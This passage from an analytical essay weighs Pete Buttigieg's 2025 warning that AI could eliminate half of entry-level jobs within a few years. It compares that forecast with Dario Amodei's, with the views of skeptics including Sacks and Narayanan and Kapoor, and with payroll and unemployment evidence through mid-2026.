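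In a clip that Rupar posted the same day, probably from the same program, Buttigieg said he was shocked to hear House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, say that Congress shouldn't rush. "What have they been doing this entire time?" he asked. He had good grounds to ask. In August, 18 members of Congress had asked Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. At the start of September, House Republicans expected to do little that month beyond must-pass bills, Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026) reported.

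The comparison with aviation is a real policy idea, and Buttigieg was well placed to make it because the Federal Aviation Administration is part of the department he had led. American regulators have to approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and they can ground it later if it proves dangerous. A similar system for AI would presumably require companies to get permission before releasing their most powerful models. It would also qualify his claim that AI can't be stopped, since a regulator could block one dangerous system without ending AI development everywhere.

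As Beeton reports it, though, the proposal leaves out which systems would need approval, what tests they would have to pass and what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Khanna, who had made the same comparison within about a day of Coxon's resignation, was more specific. He wanted a new federal agency, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, and legal protection for researchers who reported dangers.

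By then, it was no longer unusual for a leading Democrat to call for urgent attention to AI. On the day of Buttigieg's interview, Barack Obama was urging the party to make AI a campaign issue, while Trump complained of "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Fortune, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). Vice President Vance suspected that AI companies' requests for regulation were a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a guide that Transformer published on December 1. The guide covers Buttigieg and seven other leading possible candidates from the two parties, so voters will increasingly compare his ideas with his rivals'.

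Buttigieg's call for federal rules put him at odds with Vance, but by his own reasoning in 2025, safety rules would do little about job losses. Buttigieg had suggested a dividend for people who lost their jobs, but apparently didn't say how large it would be or where the money would come from.

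## Were the warnings hype?

On August 5, 2025, about a week after its interview with Buttigieg, NPR replayed his forecast about entry-level jobs to Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has long studied AI and work. Inskeep asked whether Buttigieg was right to raise the concern, and Brynjolfsson said he was "spot on." Brynjolfsson's reason was the underreaction claim, that AI was advancing enormously while people paid very little attention to how the economy would adapt. Inskeep did not ask whether half of entry-level jobs might disappear within three or four years, and Brynjolfsson did not offer an opinion on that.

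Brynjolfsson added that AI was creating jobs as well as destroying them, which Buttigieg had left out. He said the jobs changing most were in software engineering and call centers, where he could already see some effects on entry-level workers. He called the comparison with the industrial Midwest "very apt", because the country had left many people behind when they lost their jobs to trade and might do so again. These comments support Buttigieg's description of the kind of harm, but not his suggestion that it could be ten or 100 times more disruptive. When Brynjolfsson proposed retraining, Inskeep replied that such programs had not helped Midwestern workers much, and Brynjolfsson agreed that it was hard.

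### Objections from AI skeptics

Some well-known AI skeptics have made general arguments that would apply to Buttigieg's warnings, although they were not replying to him.

A few days after the NPR follow-up, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the moratorium on state AI laws, wrote on X that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself." Lichtenberg (2025) reported his reasons in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. Most concern competition among AI companies, which Sacks thought would prevent any one system from taking over. The only one that has much to do with jobs is his point that people have to give AI models context, prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process before a business gets anything valuable.

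If Sacks is right, companies will still need people, but they may need fewer beginners. A law firm that used to give document review to five first-year associates might give it to an AI and have one experienced lawyer check the results. Sacks endorsed the saying that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better, not to AI itself, but that distinction would hardly help the five associates. He was also describing AI as it was in August 2025, while Buttigieg was forecasting 2028 and 2029.

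Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more thorough objection. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute a few months before Buttigieg's warnings, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and workers and organizations have to change their habits. Electricity didn't clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. They also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

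This argument counts against Buttigieg's timeline more than against his comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they can accept that AI will change life enormously. They would expect the change to be slow enough for people and institutions to adapt, which would make a politician's warning less urgent.

The best reply is that hiring can change much faster than a whole organization. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electric motors. But a manager who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year can leave that job unfilled today, even if the company has not yet learned to use AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have already lost a substantial number of jobs.

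The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that constant talk of imminent AGI helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse to do nothing, on the grounds that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. It thinks warnings about existential risk often have the same effect, because they also make AI seem all-powerful.

Buttigieg did not mention AGI, and he wanted the government to do more, so much of this criticism does not apply to him. It also does not refute his jobs forecast, because a prediction can be correct even if a company profits from it. The criticism applies best to his claim that nobody can stop AI. A company that wanted no limits on its work would welcome that claim from a leading Democrat. In Buttigieg's defense, Chinese developers exist even if mentioning them serves American companies' interests.

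### An AI executive's number

Buttigieg did not tell NPR where he got his forecast, but it closely resembles Amodei's. Amodei warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Buttigieg left out "white-collar", so his version could also cover trainee electricians and warehouse workers. If he meant only certain occupations, as NPR's second transcript suggests, the two forecasts are about the same size. His timeframe was narrower. Three or four years from July 2025 is mid-2028 or mid-2029, whereas Amodei's range runs from May 2026 to May 2030. This makes Buttigieg's forecast easier to test, but he gave no reason for narrowing the range. He also left out Amodei's prediction about unemployment.

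The rest of Buttigieg's argument in July also resembled Amodei's. Amodei told Axios that AI could be steered but not stopped, and he worried that it would concentrate wealth and leave ordinary people with less power. Axios added that China would keep going even if the United States slowed down. Buttigieg may have got these points from several people, but his forecast is not clearly independent of Amodei's.

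Amodei had an obvious commercial interest in the subject. CNN (2025) called him "also a salesman" and asked readers to imagine a soda executive announcing that soda-making technology had become good enough to ruin the global economy. Telling employers that a product can do the work of half their junior staff is close to advertising it, even if the speaker is sincerely worried. Amodei had spent the day of the Axios interview on stage promoting his company's latest models. He knew that critics accused him of hype, and he replied that they should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare for heavy job losses, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

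In Amodei's defense, he suggested that the government might take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of their models and redistribute it, which he noted was not in his economic interest. He also knew more than outsiders about what the next models might do, but he had no similar advantage in predicting how quickly banks and law firms would stop hiring.

Buttigieg could reasonably have repeated the number if he had attributed it to Amodei. Listeners could then have allowed for Amodei's interests, and Inskeep could have asked why Buttigieg believed him. By not naming a source, Buttigieg made a contested forecast sound like common knowledge and risked his own credibility on a number that Amodei might later revise.

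Amodei partly revised his position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that in May 2026 he was invoking the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may use so much more of it that total demand for what goes into it rises. If AI does 90% of a lawyer's job, the lawyer can spend all day on the other 10% and serve ten times as many clients. That only saves lawyers' jobs if there are enough new clients, and finding them takes time. Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, so the economy might not adjust smoothly. In June he again warned that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

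Other executives also disagreed with each other. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Sam Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how much AI would have affected entry-level work by then. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same week that there was still "a real possibility" of displacement on a very large scale. Altman has products to sell too, and public fear of job losses may hurt his business. A politician therefore can't settle the question by quoting an executive.

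Rob Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF (2025), doubted that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would be a disaster, even if the prediction were correct. He said the loss would equal only about six weeks of normal churn, the constant movement of people between jobs. But someone who leaves a job in normal churn can usually look for another of the same kind, and a new graduate would have a harder time doing so if half the entry-level jobs no longer existed.

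### What had happened by mid-2026?

Halving entry-level jobs in three or four years would require a very fast decline. At a steady rate, employers would have to cut about 16% of the remaining jobs each year to reach half in four years (1 − 0.5^(1/4)), or about 21% each year to reach half in three (1 − 0.5^(1/3)).

Some of the best evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, who published the first version of a study of young workers a few weeks after his NPR interview. For the latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records up to June 2026 for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They then compared employment in these groups from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

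Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers before, there were now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore say that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

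That 19% gap does not match the forecast of 16% to 21% a year, because it took more than three and a half years to develop and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The actual fall was 11%, or only about 3% a year.

The decline has been somewhat faster lately. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap at 15% in July 2025, the month of Buttigieg's interview, so exposed young workers fell behind their peers by roughly another 5% in the following 11 months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows that actual employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell over the past year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. At those rates, young women's jobs would take more than 12 years to halve, and young men's about 22 years. Buttigieg's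 forecast implies a steady decline three to seven times as fast.

AI may not have caused all of the decline. Young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed jobs, where AI is an unlikely explanation. The gap between exposed and other young workers shrinks when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before ChatGPT was released. Fortune (2026) reported that critics pushed back immediately after the first version of the paper was published.

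Still, AI is probably part of the explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies. Older workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than mainly as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what experienced workers learn on the job.

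Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of firing more of them, which may be why unemployment has barely changed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at government survey data for June, July and August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first jobs. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had not been searching. This is consistent with the payroll study, because young people who cannot become programmers may be taking jobs in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment has grown.

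Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment and that he did not expect it to within a year (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). But he too noted that hiring had softened for young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

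Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US gave a more worrying figure that November. They estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain some of the shortfall. In industries that used AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% smaller than usual. The share of postings doesn't measure the number of jobs, but even a 3% to 8% fall in entry-level jobs would be far less than half.

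### Could the jobs still disappear by 2029?

The evidence so far counts against a steady decline, but Buttigieg never predicted one. In its May 2025 article, Axios expected the change to come "gradually and then suddenly". Companies might experiment cautiously with AI for several years, then stop hiring beginners almost all at once when they see competitors saving money.

This could happen without mass layoffs. Nobody stays in the 22-to-25 age group for more than four years. If its members were spread evenly by age and companies stopped hiring young people, half of the group would age out in two years. A total freeze is very unlikely, but the example shows how quickly a change in hiring could affect young workers.

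Data from June 2026 can't rule out a sudden collapse that begins in 2027 and makes the forecast true. Its three-year version runs to mid-2028 and its four-year version to mid-2029. But each year without a large fall makes the forecast less likely to come true. If entry-level jobs fell by 5% in the first year, they would then have to fall by about 19% a year to halve by mid-2029, or by 27% a year to halve by mid-2028. Buttigieg also said only that the jobs "might" not be there, so he would not strictly have been wrong even if most of them survived.

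People also disagree about when AI became good enough to replace workers. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, who said that until December 2025 AI could not do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. He meant that employers were using AI as an excuse. If he is right, AI caused little of the decline before 2026, which helps the skeptics' case. Buttigieg could respond that the data end in June 2026 and so cover only about six months in which AI could replace workers.

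### A skeptical economist's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who has long doubted the more optimistic forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, gave a lower estimate. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be "huge", but he thought Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs was "still unrealistic". Guggenheim described the estimate as 10% job displacement, although Acemoglu was talking about what AI could do, and employers may keep people in some of those jobs.

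Acemoglu's 10% covers all jobs, while Buttigieg's 50% covers only entry-level ones, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. If one job in five were entry-level, halving those jobs would eliminate 10% of all jobs, the same as Acemoglu's total. The two men would then disagree mainly about how fast the losses would come and how many would fall on beginners. Losing 10% of jobs over ten years, or about 1% a year, would give people some time to retrain or retire and schools time to change what they teach. The same losses over three or four years, nearly all among people in their early twenties, would be much harder to manage.

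### Was he right about the speed of AI?

Buttigieg's general claim that AI would bring changes like those of the Industrial Revolution, only faster, has held up better than his number. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and "over a vastly shorter time frame", Guggenheim reported. Some signers, such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, share Amodei's interest in the subject. But the signers also included 16 Nobel laureates, Acemoglu among them, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The statement is also a forecast, and a hedged one, but it shows that Buttigieg's comparison was no longer unusual among economists a year after he made it.

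Acemoglu admitted that the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him, especially in coding. By December 2026, AI could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. People who dismissed Buttigieg's warnings in 2025 because they expected AI progress to stall soon were mistaken.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not make that mistake, because their argument allows for AI methods improving at any speed. They expect the delay to come when organizations try to use those methods, and the evidence on that point still favors them over Buttigieg. He predicted that each facet of life would be very different in less than four years. More than a year into that period, unemployment was still close to 4%, and companies in the payroll study employed about nine-tenths as many young people in the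 exposed occupations as before ChatGPT.
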